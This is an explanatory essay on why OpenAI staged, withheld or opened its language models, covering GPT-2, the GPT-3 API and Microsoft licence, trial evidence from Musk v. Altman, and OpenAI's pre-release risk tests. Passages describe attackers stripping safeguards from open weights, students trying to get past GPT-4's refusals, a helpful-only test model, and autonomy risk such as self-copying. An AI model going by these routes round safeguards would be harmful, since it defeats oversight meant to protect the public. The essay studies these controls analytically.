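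The period was also short. OpenAI released the full model less than three months after the 774-million version, and the nine-month staged release included no national election in the United States, the occasion that had worried some OpenAI staff in 2018. Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report, later wrote in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Someone planning a disinformation campaign may also take months to adopt a new tool.

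The smaller models were a useful guide to the full one only in some respects. The 774-million-parameter version scored so close to the full model on Cornell's credibility scale that it gave a fair indication of how readers would receive the full model's text. It was a poorer guide to misuse, which OpenAI expected to become more likely as outputs grew more reliable and coherent. Most of what OpenAI learned about the full model's text came from its partners and its own detector research, which required private access to that model but no public release of smaller versions. The public releases did show what ordinary users would build, including a code-completion tool and a grammar assistant.

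The staged release could also have revealed harm that doesn't require a malicious user, such as bias. OpenAI tested GPT-2 for biases about gender, race and religion, and published the results in a model card, a short document describing a model's limits. OpenAI called these tests incomplete and said the field had no settled way to study bias.

The monitoring alone therefore could not justify releasing the full model. It supported the claim that crude, easily detected abuse had not followed the earlier releases, but not that the full model was safe. OpenAI did not claim that it was safe, and wrote that it could not be aware of all threats and that motivated people could replicate language models without its help. Replication was the stronger reason for the release. OpenGPT-2 and larger models were already public, so keeping the full model private would have protected little, even if there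 had been clear proof of misuse. If nobody had replicated GPT-2, the same monitoring results would have been weak grounds for a release that could not be undone.

### What became of the feared harms

GPT-2's later record gives little support to the most alarming forecasts of 2019, although that record has the same gaps as OpenAI's monitoring. The model soon stopped mattering as a separate source of risk. In 2024, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy showed how to train GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, though only the smallest version, which OpenAI had published on the first day (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). By then, much larger models than the one OpenAI had withheld were also free to download, so a propagandist had no reason to prefer GPT-2.

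GPT-2's successors did attract the kind of user that forum monitoring would have missed. OpenAI and Microsoft caught state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which follow instructions and write working code. GPT-2 could do neither reliably. The case supports the general forecast that capable attackers would use language models, but it is not evidence that withholding GPT-2 prevented anything. OpenAI also could not have caught users of downloaded GPT-2 weights in the same way.

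Jack Clark had defended the GPT-2 decision as OpenAI's policy director. According to Willison, Clark still supported one of its recommendations in 2024, that governments should monitor the effects of AI more systematically. He had become warier of giving governments new powers over AI, because they rarely give such powers back.

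## Why did OpenAI keep GPT-3 and GPT-4 closed?

In June 2020, seven months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API but did not release its weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also kept secret how it had built the model. The company gave both commercial and safety reasons each time, but in 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said competition mattered more than safety at that point.

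### The need for money

OpenAI's finances changed during the staged release of GPT-2. Kahn reported in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019) that the nonprofit was competing with laboratories whose parent companies ran large cloud businesses and so did not pay market rates for computing. Musk, its biggest early donor, had reduced his commitment in 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

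OpenAI (2019) wrote when it announced the deal that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this "would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

The investment did not stop OpenAI from publishing the full GPT-2 less than four months later, but OpenAI was not selling GPT-2. Within a year of the deal, it had a product to sell. TechTalks compared the 2019 promise with the commercial release of GPT-3 and concluded that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company.

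### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2020

In a Q&A about the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. First, selling access "helps us pay for our ongoing AI research, safety, and policy efforts". Second, OpenAI argued that only big companies could run such large models, and that an API would make them available to smaller ones. Third, it said an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI could not predict how people would use its models, so it thought it "inherently safer" to start with limited access and broaden it than to release something it could not take back.

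The argument about size was sound in 2020. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, so a user would have needed a cluster of expensive chips to run it. But that requirement would also have stopped most spammers and pranksters from running a downloaded copy, which weakens the argument about misuse. Among attackers, mainly governments and large criminal groups could have afforded the hardware, though a hosting company could have rented the model out to everyone else. When OpenAI explained the decision to the NTIA in 2024, it repeated the reasons about revenue and misuse but left out the one about size.

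The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. The two positions are compatible if an API lets OpenAI prevent or limit misuse.

### How an API gives the developer control

An API customer has an account and a secret key, which the customer's software sends with each request. OpenAI's server looks up the key, checks the account's standing and recent usage, then runs the model and returns the answer. OpenAI can filter the model's inputs and outputs and keep a record of both. Its staff can search those records for suspicious patterns, link them to an account, and ban the customer by making the server reject the key.

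A rate limit is a cap on how much an account may generate in a given time. It bears directly on the fear that someone would use a language model to flood a public consultation with fake comments. If an account can generate r comments a minute and a campaign needs N comments in T minutes, the campaign needs at least

N / (r × T)

accounts. With a limit of one comment a minute, a million comments in a week would take about a hundred accounts. That is little protection if anyone can open an account in seconds, and a good deal more if a person has to approve each one.

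In 2020 OpenAI required customers to have each application they built on GPT-3 reviewed and approved before it went live. The review asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. OpenAI was most wary of applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. ChatGPT, which it opened to the public in November 2022, was close to that kind of application. Its users did not need approval for their planned uses, so OpenAI had to rely more on detecting abuse after it happened.

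These controls also applied to researchers, who needed permission from OpenAI, the company selling GPT-3, to study it. Anyone with a computer could study GPT-2. By September 2020, OpenAI's academic access programme had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with a very limited number of them.

### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 for use in its own products, and described this as a way to democratise AI. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" in its announcement the same day, and stressed that API customers would keep their access.

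Musk wrote on Twitter two days later that the deal seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Microsoft's lawyer confronted him with the post at the trial of his lawsuit, and Musk testified that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was still free to release its technology to the public, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Even if OpenAI was free to publish GPT-3, doing so would have made Microsoft's exclusive licence nearly worthless. The fear of misuse could fade, for instance once other developers had published similar models, but Microsoft would still want the exclusivity it had paid for. The licence came three months after the API, so it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI withheld the weights in June 2020, but it gave OpenAI more reason to withhold them later. The two companies' revised terms of October 2025 explicitly cover open-weight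 models.

### GPT-4 and the secrecy about its design

GPT-4 was much better than its predecessors and more valuable. It scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

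One graph in the report shows how carefully OpenAI did this. The company had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of its computing power. It published the form of the equation it used,

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computing power spent on training, L is the model's error in predicting text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the smaller models. But OpenAI drew the graph in units of GPT-4's own computing power, so that GPT-4 sits at 1. Readers can see that the prediction was accurate but not how much computing power GPT-4 took.

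Hiding the method made sense for a company worried about misuse, since published methods had helped the students at Brown University rebuild GPT-2. GPT-4 had no comparable substitute. Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online a few weeks earlier, but it scored 84.2% on a test of everyday common sense, compared with 95.3% for GPT-4. If GPT-4 was dangerous, keeping it closed could therefore prevent more harm than keeping GPT-2 closed had in late 2019. But a company worried about competition from Google would have hidden the same things, so the secrecy alone does not show which worry motivated OpenAI.

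The day after GPT-4's launch, Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping the model closed, according to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. He said that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models grew more capable.

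Sutskever gave much the same answer at Stanford that spring. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), the interviewer asked whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed cash from Microsoft and others. Sutskever replied that capabilities were "still not that high" and that the field was "in the competitive phase". He thought that safety would one day be the obvious reason for keeping models closed, and gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological laboratory on its own, including renting the space and hiring the technicians.

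This is better evidence of motive than the technical report, because OpenAI had more to gain from appearing cautious than competitive. It is less informative about OpenAI's motive in 2020. GPT-3 was less capable than GPT-4, but the harms OpenAI worried about then, such as spam and fake public comments, also required much less capability than running a laboratory.

Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong," Sutskever answered. "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing makes no sense if AI will eventually be extremely powerful, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. OpenAI released gpt-oss less than two and a half years later. Sutskever had already told Musk in 2016 that OpenAI should become less open over time.

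### The critics' case

Many critics thought OpenAI was citing safety to protect its business. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, wrote on downes.ca that Sutskever's case against open-sourcing was about "business sense" rather than "safety sense". Musk argued in his complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI Sued by Elon Musk for Violating Non-Profit Charter*, that the reason for the secrecy was obvious: OpenAI and Microsoft "stand to make a fortune". Microsoft had by then invested far more than its first $1 billion. One of Musk's lawyers put the total for 2019 to 2023 at $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

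The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The verdict does little to explain why OpenAI kept GPT-4 closed, because the judge had told the lawyers that the case was about breach of a charitable trust, not the safety of AI.

Other critics argued that the secrecy was bad for safety. Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted that a company had every right to keep such details private, but asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some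 academic institutions access. OpenAI also wrote that it planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness.

OpenAI may also have had a legal motive. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, some of which is probably copyrighted, and a company that describes its data may give evidence to people who want to sue it. When Vincent raised this, Sutskever answered that training data is a form of technology and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

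The critics were right that commercial interests weighed heavily, and Sutskever agreed with them about GPT-4. Their charge that safety was only a cover is harder to support. OpenAI listed revenue first among its reasons in 2020 and named competition before safety in 2023, which a company hiding its commercial motives would be unlikely to do. It had also made the safety argument in its Charter two years before it had anything to sell. Jess Whittlestone, of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but objected to the company making that judgment itself. She wanted independent third parties to have a larger say in whether a model should be released.

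### The hackers OpenAI caught

The best evidence that keeping the models closed helped safety came in February 2024, when OpenAI shut down the accounts of five hacking groups linked to governments. The table summarises what the groups did, based on OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

| Group | Linked to | What it used OpenAI's models for |
|---|---|---|
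| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Researching companies and security tools, fixing code, writing text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, coding, learning how to hide programs on a computer |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran | Help with app and web code, phishing text, learning how malicious software avoids detection |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding defence experts in the Asia-Pacific region, understanding known software flaws, drafting phishing text |
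| Forest Blizzard | Russia | Researching satellite communications and radar imaging, help with scripts |

Most of these requests would look innocent coming from a student or a programmer. OpenAI found the groups with help from Microsoft, whose *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes the process. Microsoft was already tracking more than 300 hacking groups and knew some of the servers and online identities they used. It passed information about activity from these sources to OpenAI, which could then look for misuse on its platform. Closed access made this possible, because the hackers had to connect to OpenAI's servers. But the method works best against groups that somebody is already watching. The model's refusals played a smaller part, although Microsoft recorded that the model declined to help Salmon Typhoon write code that appeared malicious.

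The hackers gained little. OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work beyond what public non-AI tools already allowed. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks that used the models and no particularly novel techniques. A month later, OpenAI told the NTIA that it could not have disrupted the groups if the weights had been public. That was correct, but hackers lose little when they lose access to a model that adds little to what they can do. This makes it hard to argue that closure had prevented much harm, and it weakens the incident as an argument against publishing models of that generation.

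The bans may not have lasted, either. A banned group can open new accounts under other names or go to another supplier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users apparently based in China who seemed to have used, or tried to use, another American laboratory's models as well as OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it could not stop every instance of misuse. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how many other groups went unnoticed, and both companies benefit from showing that their supervision works.

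The API did give OpenAI much better information than it had got about GPT-2 by searching public forums. In May 2024 the company reported that it had closed accounts linked to covert influence operations, the kind of deception it had feared from GPT-2, and that the operations had not significantly increased their audiences by using its services (OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024)). Being able to find real propagandists and see what they were doing would matter more with a model that gave them a bigger advantage. But this evidence did not exist when OpenAI closed GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it can support those decisions only in hindsight.

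### What OpenAI went on publishing

OpenAI published the weights of the image-matching model CLIP and the speech recogniser Whisper after it launched the GPT-3 API and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Neither the need for revenue nor the partnership, then, led it to close every model. In its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI listed brand, recruiting and attracting outside developers among the reasons companies publish weights, so a company can have commercial reasons to open some models while closing others.

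OpenAI also did not close everything it sold. In March 2023, about six months after publishing Whisper's weights, it began selling access to the model through its API. Customers would pay to avoid running the model themselves. But Whisper was a side product, and speech recognition did not raise the same fears of spam and propaganda as text generation, so OpenAI could publish it with little harm to its main business or its safety policy.

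GPT-2 is a more useful comparison because OpenAI feared its misuse but did not sell it. OpenAI published the full model after nine months. It also feared the misuse of GPT-3, but it sold that model and had still not published the weights when gpt-oss came out in 2025. This suggests that fear alone delayed publication and that revenue helped keep GPT-3 closed. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-3 was also more capable, and OpenAI had no API to offer as an alternative in 2019. OpenAI's leaders did privately discuss an open language model in 2022.

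By 2024, Meta and others had published models at least as capable as the original GPT-3, so releasing its weights would have added very little risk. Fear of misuse can hardly explain why OpenAI still kept them closed, although few people would have had much use for GPT-3 by then.

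## What do OpenAI's internal messages of 2022 say about open release?

On 1 October 2022, while OpenAI was still selling access to GPT-3, Sam Altman told its board that he wanted to give away a language model of about the same ability. He hoped to create one that could run on consumer hardware and to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought this would help discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models, and wrote that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Willison (2026) published the passage and cited Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, as its source.

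Stability AI, a start-up, had become famous that summer for Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. Altman was therefore arguing for an open model on competitive grounds more than two years before DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1.

### How a free model could hold back rivals

Altman did not explain in this passage why a free model would keep money away from other companies, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Let V(q) be what a model of quality q is worth to its users, and let f be the quality of the best free model. Users have little reason to pay more for a new model than

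V(q) − V(f),

which is the value it adds to what they can get for nothing. If the model costs C to train, an investor needs this difference to be larger than C. Suppose a planned model would be worth $50 million and cost $10 million to train. That looks like a good investment if nothing similar is free. If OpenAI has already given away a model worth $45 million to the same users, only $5 million is left and the investor loses money. Marginal risk involves the same subtraction, so a free model lowers both the harm that the next release would add and the reward for making it.

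The argument is weaker for start-ups that would build on the free model instead of training their own, because their costs fall and they may find it easier to raise money.

OpenAI would have given up fairly little by openly releasing a model comparable to GPT-3. Some customers might have stopped paying for GPT-3, but the company had a much better model, GPT-4, on the way. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which the former board member Helen Toner testified that the board had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. GPT-3 itself was far too large for consumer hardware, even in compressed form, so OpenAI would have had to train a much smaller model that performed about as well.

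The remark about funding came around the time Stability was raising money, in a round that eventually valued it at $1 billion, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI was negotiating a new $10 billion investment from Microsoft. In the same month, its leaders discussed Reid Hoffman, an early backer who had co-founded a rival laboratory called Inflection. Altman wrote that OpenAI now had the leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors, and Greg Brockman planned to ask one prospective investor whether he would accept such a condition. Releasing a free model would have been another way to limit rivals' funding.

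### Sutskever and Murati on Stability

In a 2022 text exchange that Heath reproduced, Sutskever complained that OpenAI was treating open source as a "side show" and "def not going far enough to really hurt stability". He may have wanted a bigger effort, or he may have thought a half-hearted one was not worth making. Either way, he was judging an open release by how much it would hurt a competitor, Stability AI, rather than by how dangerous it was.

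In March 2023, Sutskever said publicly that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly. The two views are compatible if the aim is to give away older technology to weaken rivals while keeping the best models secret. The text is too short to show whether he thought this in 2022.

Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, thought OpenAI was missing a chance to set standards among a fast-growing group of developers eager to build things. She wanted to bring its technology to as many people as possible, which she expected would "long term maximize our chance of maintaining lead, reducing competition". Developers who learn one company's tools tend to keep using them, so her strategy depended on releasing something good and supporting it over time, while Altman's depended more on being first.

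Murati also objected to rushing a release. She wrote that it was "not in line at all with my motivations" to push one out within a couple of weeks, no matter what, because OpenAI had heard that Stability was about to open-source a similar model. She and Altman both wanted to limit competition, but she did not want OpenAI to base its schedule on Stability's plans.

Neither text names the model it is about, and Heath does not say what day they were sent. They fit the plan in Altman's email, but they could be about another project, since OpenAI had other open releases that year, including Whisper in September.

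### Was safety part of the discussion?

Altman, Sutskever and Murati do not mention misuse, safety tests or safeguards in any of these passages. Two years earlier, OpenAI had defended the API as the safer choice. Altman now proposed an irreversible release of a model about as capable as GPT-3, and in the passage that Willison published, he argued for it on competitive grounds.

Altman treated Stability's expected release as a reason to hurry and drew no conclusion from it about risk. He could have made a reasonable safety case for release. OpenAI had watched people use GPT-3 for two years, and if Stability was about to publish a similar model anyway, OpenAI's release would have added little risk.

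On a more generous reading, discouraging powerful open models was itself a safety goal, since fewer well-funded laboratories might mean less of a race. But the plan would have given everyone a model as capable as GPT-3 at once, so any safety gain would have had to come from rivals failing to fund stronger models. Altman did not make that argument in the passage either.

Altman did refer to "extensive discussions" of open-source strategy, which may have covered misuse. One paragraph is weak evidence that nobody at OpenAI had thought about misuse, but it is better evidence of what Altman expected to persuade the board. The board's formal duty was to OpenAI's mission, which took precedence over profit according to the terms the company had offered investors in 2018. Altman still chose to tell the board about rivals and their funding.

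### Where the documents come from

The texts became public before the email. Heath wrote in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* on 16 January 2026 that thousands of pages of evidence had been unsealed the week before. Willison posted the email on 20 July, two months after the trial ended, but did not say when the court had released it. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) gives exhibit numbers for many other documents, some also about openness.

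| Document | Written | Exhibit number | Reproduced or described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's email to Musk on proprietary AI | May 2016 | 532 | The Verge |
| Andrej Karpathy's email on open research and Google | January 2018 | 749 | The Verge |
| Altman's texts to Musk on the GPT-3 licence | October 2020 | 105 | The Verge |
| Altman's email to the board | 1 October 2022 | None given | Willison |
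| Sutskever's and Murati's texts | 2022 | None given | Heath |

The Verge last updated its list on 1 May 2026, about two weeks before closing arguments, so the jury may have seen the 2022 messages even though they are not on the list.

The two sides in a lawsuit chose which of OpenAI's messages to present as evidence. OpenAI (2025) attached its own exhibits when it asked the judge to dismiss Musk's claims of fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of a charitable trust. The court's *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) limited each side to the exhibits on its list. Musk owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) ruled that his "potential financial incentives are directly at issue".

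Lawyers arguing claims of this kind have reason to look for messages about money, promises and motives, and a routine safety review would have helped neither side much. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that the judge also kept the dangers of AI out of the trial. Competition therefore probably takes up a larger share of the public record than it did of OpenAI's actual discussions. But Altman and his colleagues were writing privately to each other, so their messages are better evidence of motive than OpenAI's blog posts.

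### What became of the plan

OpenAI did not release the model. Its next big launch, two months after the email, was ChatGPT, a closed product. Stable Diffusion, a rival's open model, seems to have influenced that launch too. According to a Forbes report that Willison quotes in *26 posts tagged “sam-altman”*, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn, then changed its mind in November after its alternatives failed to catch on internally and as tools like Stable Diffusion made the field grow rapidly.

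In May 2023, Reuters' *OpenAI readies new open-source AI model* (2023) relayed a report that the company was preparing an open-source language model, and TechCentral added that it was unlikely to compete with GPT. This may have been the model Altman had proposed or a new project. Nothing came of it for almost two years. When OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced plans for an open language model in 2025, he called it "our first since GPT-2" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

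None of these documents explains why OpenAI dropped the plan. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's huge success gave the company much more to protect. Another is that Altman had wanted to be first, but Meta's LLaMA, which leaked in March 2023, came in versions small enough to run on a home computer.

A third possibility is that Microsoft prevented an open release. When Altman reassured Musk about the GPT-3 licence in 2020, he gave API access, not weights, as an example of what OpenAI could still release. The 2022 email suggests that Altman thought OpenAI was also free to publish weights for a model of GPT-3's quality. Microsoft's terms changed with its next investment. Musk's lawyers wrote that the 2023 agreement was meant to "remove the impediments in commercialization" and gave Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's technology. They did not claim that Microsoft had blocked an open model.

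Stability got its funding, but later ran into trouble for reasons other than competition from an open OpenAI model. By November 2023 it was fielding interest from possible buyers, and Coatue, one of its largest investors, had called on its chief executive to resign. If OpenAI's leaders were watching, they had less reason by then to spend effort on hurting Stability.

The email is evidence of what OpenAI's leaders considered and valued, but because they dropped the plan, it is not evidence of what would have persuaded them to release a model. Competition from open language models grew in 2023, and OpenAI still did not release one. OpenAI had a competitive motive for openness in 2022, but other reasons, probably also commercial, outweighed it.

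### Open source at the trial

Musk claimed that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI called the suit "baseless". It also published selected emails in reply about Musk's role in the early years, but these did not address the messages of 2022.

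OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of a promise to open-source everything, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A May 2016 email from Brockman to Musk supports Savitt's claim. Google's policy staff apparently feared that OpenAI would campaign against closed AI, and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had no problem with others keeping their work proprietary and might earn revenue itself one day.

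Musk had told the court that he started xAI to "effectuate his longstanding commitments to open-source AI" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Savitt also asked whether xAI had open-sourced its advanced models, and Musk answered, "No, but it will" (The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

The exhibits contain an older argument about competition that leads to the opposite conclusion from Altman's. In January 2018 Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research, since Google could easily copy any advance and use it at a larger scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and wrote that Karpathy was right. According to a loose paraphrase in KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyers gave a similar reason in their closing argument, saying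 that the company had stopped being open source to avoid speeding up its competitors.

The two arguments are consistent because they concern different kinds of rivals. Publishing could help a rival like Google, which was far richer than OpenAI and could use whatever OpenAI published, but hurt one like Stability, which was small and depended on investors who expected its models to stand out.

The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had been obliged to be open. Musk said he would appeal.

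Two months later, Dean Ball, OpenAI's newly hired head of strategic futures, made a similar point to Altman's about funding, but as a complaint. After Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released a strong open model called Kimi K3, Ball wrote on X that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning investment in chips and data centres. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, thought his real objection was the threat to OpenAI's income. Ball was writing about the whole industry and Altman about new rivals, but both expected free models to discourage investment. Altman saw this as a benefit in 2022 because OpenAI would have been the one giving the model away.

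## What test did OpenAI set for open releases before 2025?

On 27 March 2024, sixteen months before it launched gpt-oss, OpenAI responded to a request for comments on open models from the NTIA, a US government agency. It said that tests done before a developer publishes a model's weights should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. An attacker who has the weights can change the model, so testing only the published version may underestimate the danger.

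OpenAI quoted this passage in the August 2025 gpt-oss model card as one of its "longstanding views". It had written the passage ten months before DeepSeek released R1, so it cannot have devised the standard to justify a rushed response to that model.

### What OpenAI asked of developers

In the same comment, OpenAI acknowledged that a malicious user with the weights can often remove a developer's safeguards. It thought this mattered little in March 2024, because it did not consider even its most capable models especially risky. If a later model did pose severe risks, making the outside world more resilient might make an open release safer. Companies that run critical infrastructure could get the model early and use it to strengthen their defences. Firms that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and public health systems could improve how they detect new outbreaks.

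OpenAI compared this to warning software makers about a flaw before publishing it, a comparison Jeremy Howard had also made in the debate over GPT-2. It expected the most advanced capabilities of the time to spread widely eventually, whatever any one company did, so a delay would mainly allow time to prepare. But a developer can only delay its own release; it cannot make a government improve DNA screening. OpenAI also gave no measure of how much resilience would be enough.

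OpenAI recommended such tests only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, whether the developer sold access or published the weights. It considered cheaper models much less likely to cause a catastrophe, and testing could use up a large part of a small developer's budget.

By that standard, gpt-oss-120b might not have required testing. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost about $6 million at $3 an hour, excluding the research behind it. OpenAI did test the model, and its policy by then covered any release with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of capability, regardless of cost.

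### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI had set out its own procedure three months before the comment. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four categories of catastrophic risk to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without human direction. OpenAI graded each category as low, medium, high or critical.

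For biological weapons, a "low" model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. A "medium" model gave existing experts meaningfully more help in making a known threat. A "high" model could give that kind of help to anyone with basic training in a relevant field, or enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat. A "critical" model could help anyone make a known threat, or help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one.

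Under its December 2023 policy, which covered closed models too, OpenAI planned to grade each model before and after adding safeguards, and to release it only if the second grade was medium or below in every risk category. The first grade was to reflect the "worst known case", so OpenAI would also test versions it had fine-tuned for the misuse being assessed, which later became the central idea of the gpt-oss test.

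The rule is much stricter for open weights, though OpenAI did not spell this out. Number the levels from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). Let c be the model's level before safeguards and g the number of levels by which safeguards lower it. OpenAI may release the model if

c − g ≤ 2.

A level 3 model behind an API passes if its safeguards lower the risk by one level. If attackers can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, g is close to zero and the same model fails. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a partial exception, because attackers have to restore the missing knowledge.

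OpenAI both set this test and judged whether a model passed it. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and make recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, and could do so without the group if necessary. The board could overrule that decision.

### The study of GPT-4 and biological threats

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published that January, describes OpenAI's first large test of this kind. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use both the internet and GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, an early example of testing a helpful-only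 model.

Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, then marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. They scored accuracy, completeness and innovation on a ten-point scale. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

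| Average gain from GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of the gains was statistically significant. OpenAI had made many comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would look impressive by chance. It therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI counted all 50, a gain was significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.1% of the time.

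A small study can hardly ever meet such a threshold. With n people in each half of a group, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

(z + 0.84) × √(2/n)

standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary within a group. The value of z depends on the threshold. Here n is 25. At a 5% threshold z is 1.64, and the study would probably detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. At 0.1% z is 3.09, and the difference would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large.

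OpenAI acknowledged most of this. It wrote that the study could detect only very large effects, and added in a footnote that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have required no correction. It also pointed out that the usual statistical methods guard against false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may be far worse. The correction makes real effects easier to miss, so it is a poor choice for what OpenAI called a "tripwire".

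The study could also have understated GPT-4's effect because the model had no web browsing or other tools, and students lost time trying to get around its refusals. But the tasks tested only access to information. OpenAI found that detailed instructions for dangerous work were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism is rare, which suggests that laboratory access and practical skill are bigger obstacles than information. Nobody knew how large a gain in accuracy would make an attack noticeably more likely.

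OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that the result was inconclusive. Two months later, in its comment to the NTIA, OpenAI wrote that the study had "concluded that it poses no significant marginal risk". This claim is stronger than the evidence allows. The study found no statistically significant gain, but it was too small to rule out an important one.

### The argument for marginal risk

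The biology study measured marginal risk because it counted only what GPT-4 added beyond what the internet already offered. That approach was gaining support among academics. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, cites a policy brief in which Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues urged people to judge open models against closed models or older technology.

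Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into six steps. An analyst should name the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the risk that open models add, assess how easily society could defend against that added risk, and state what remains uncertain.

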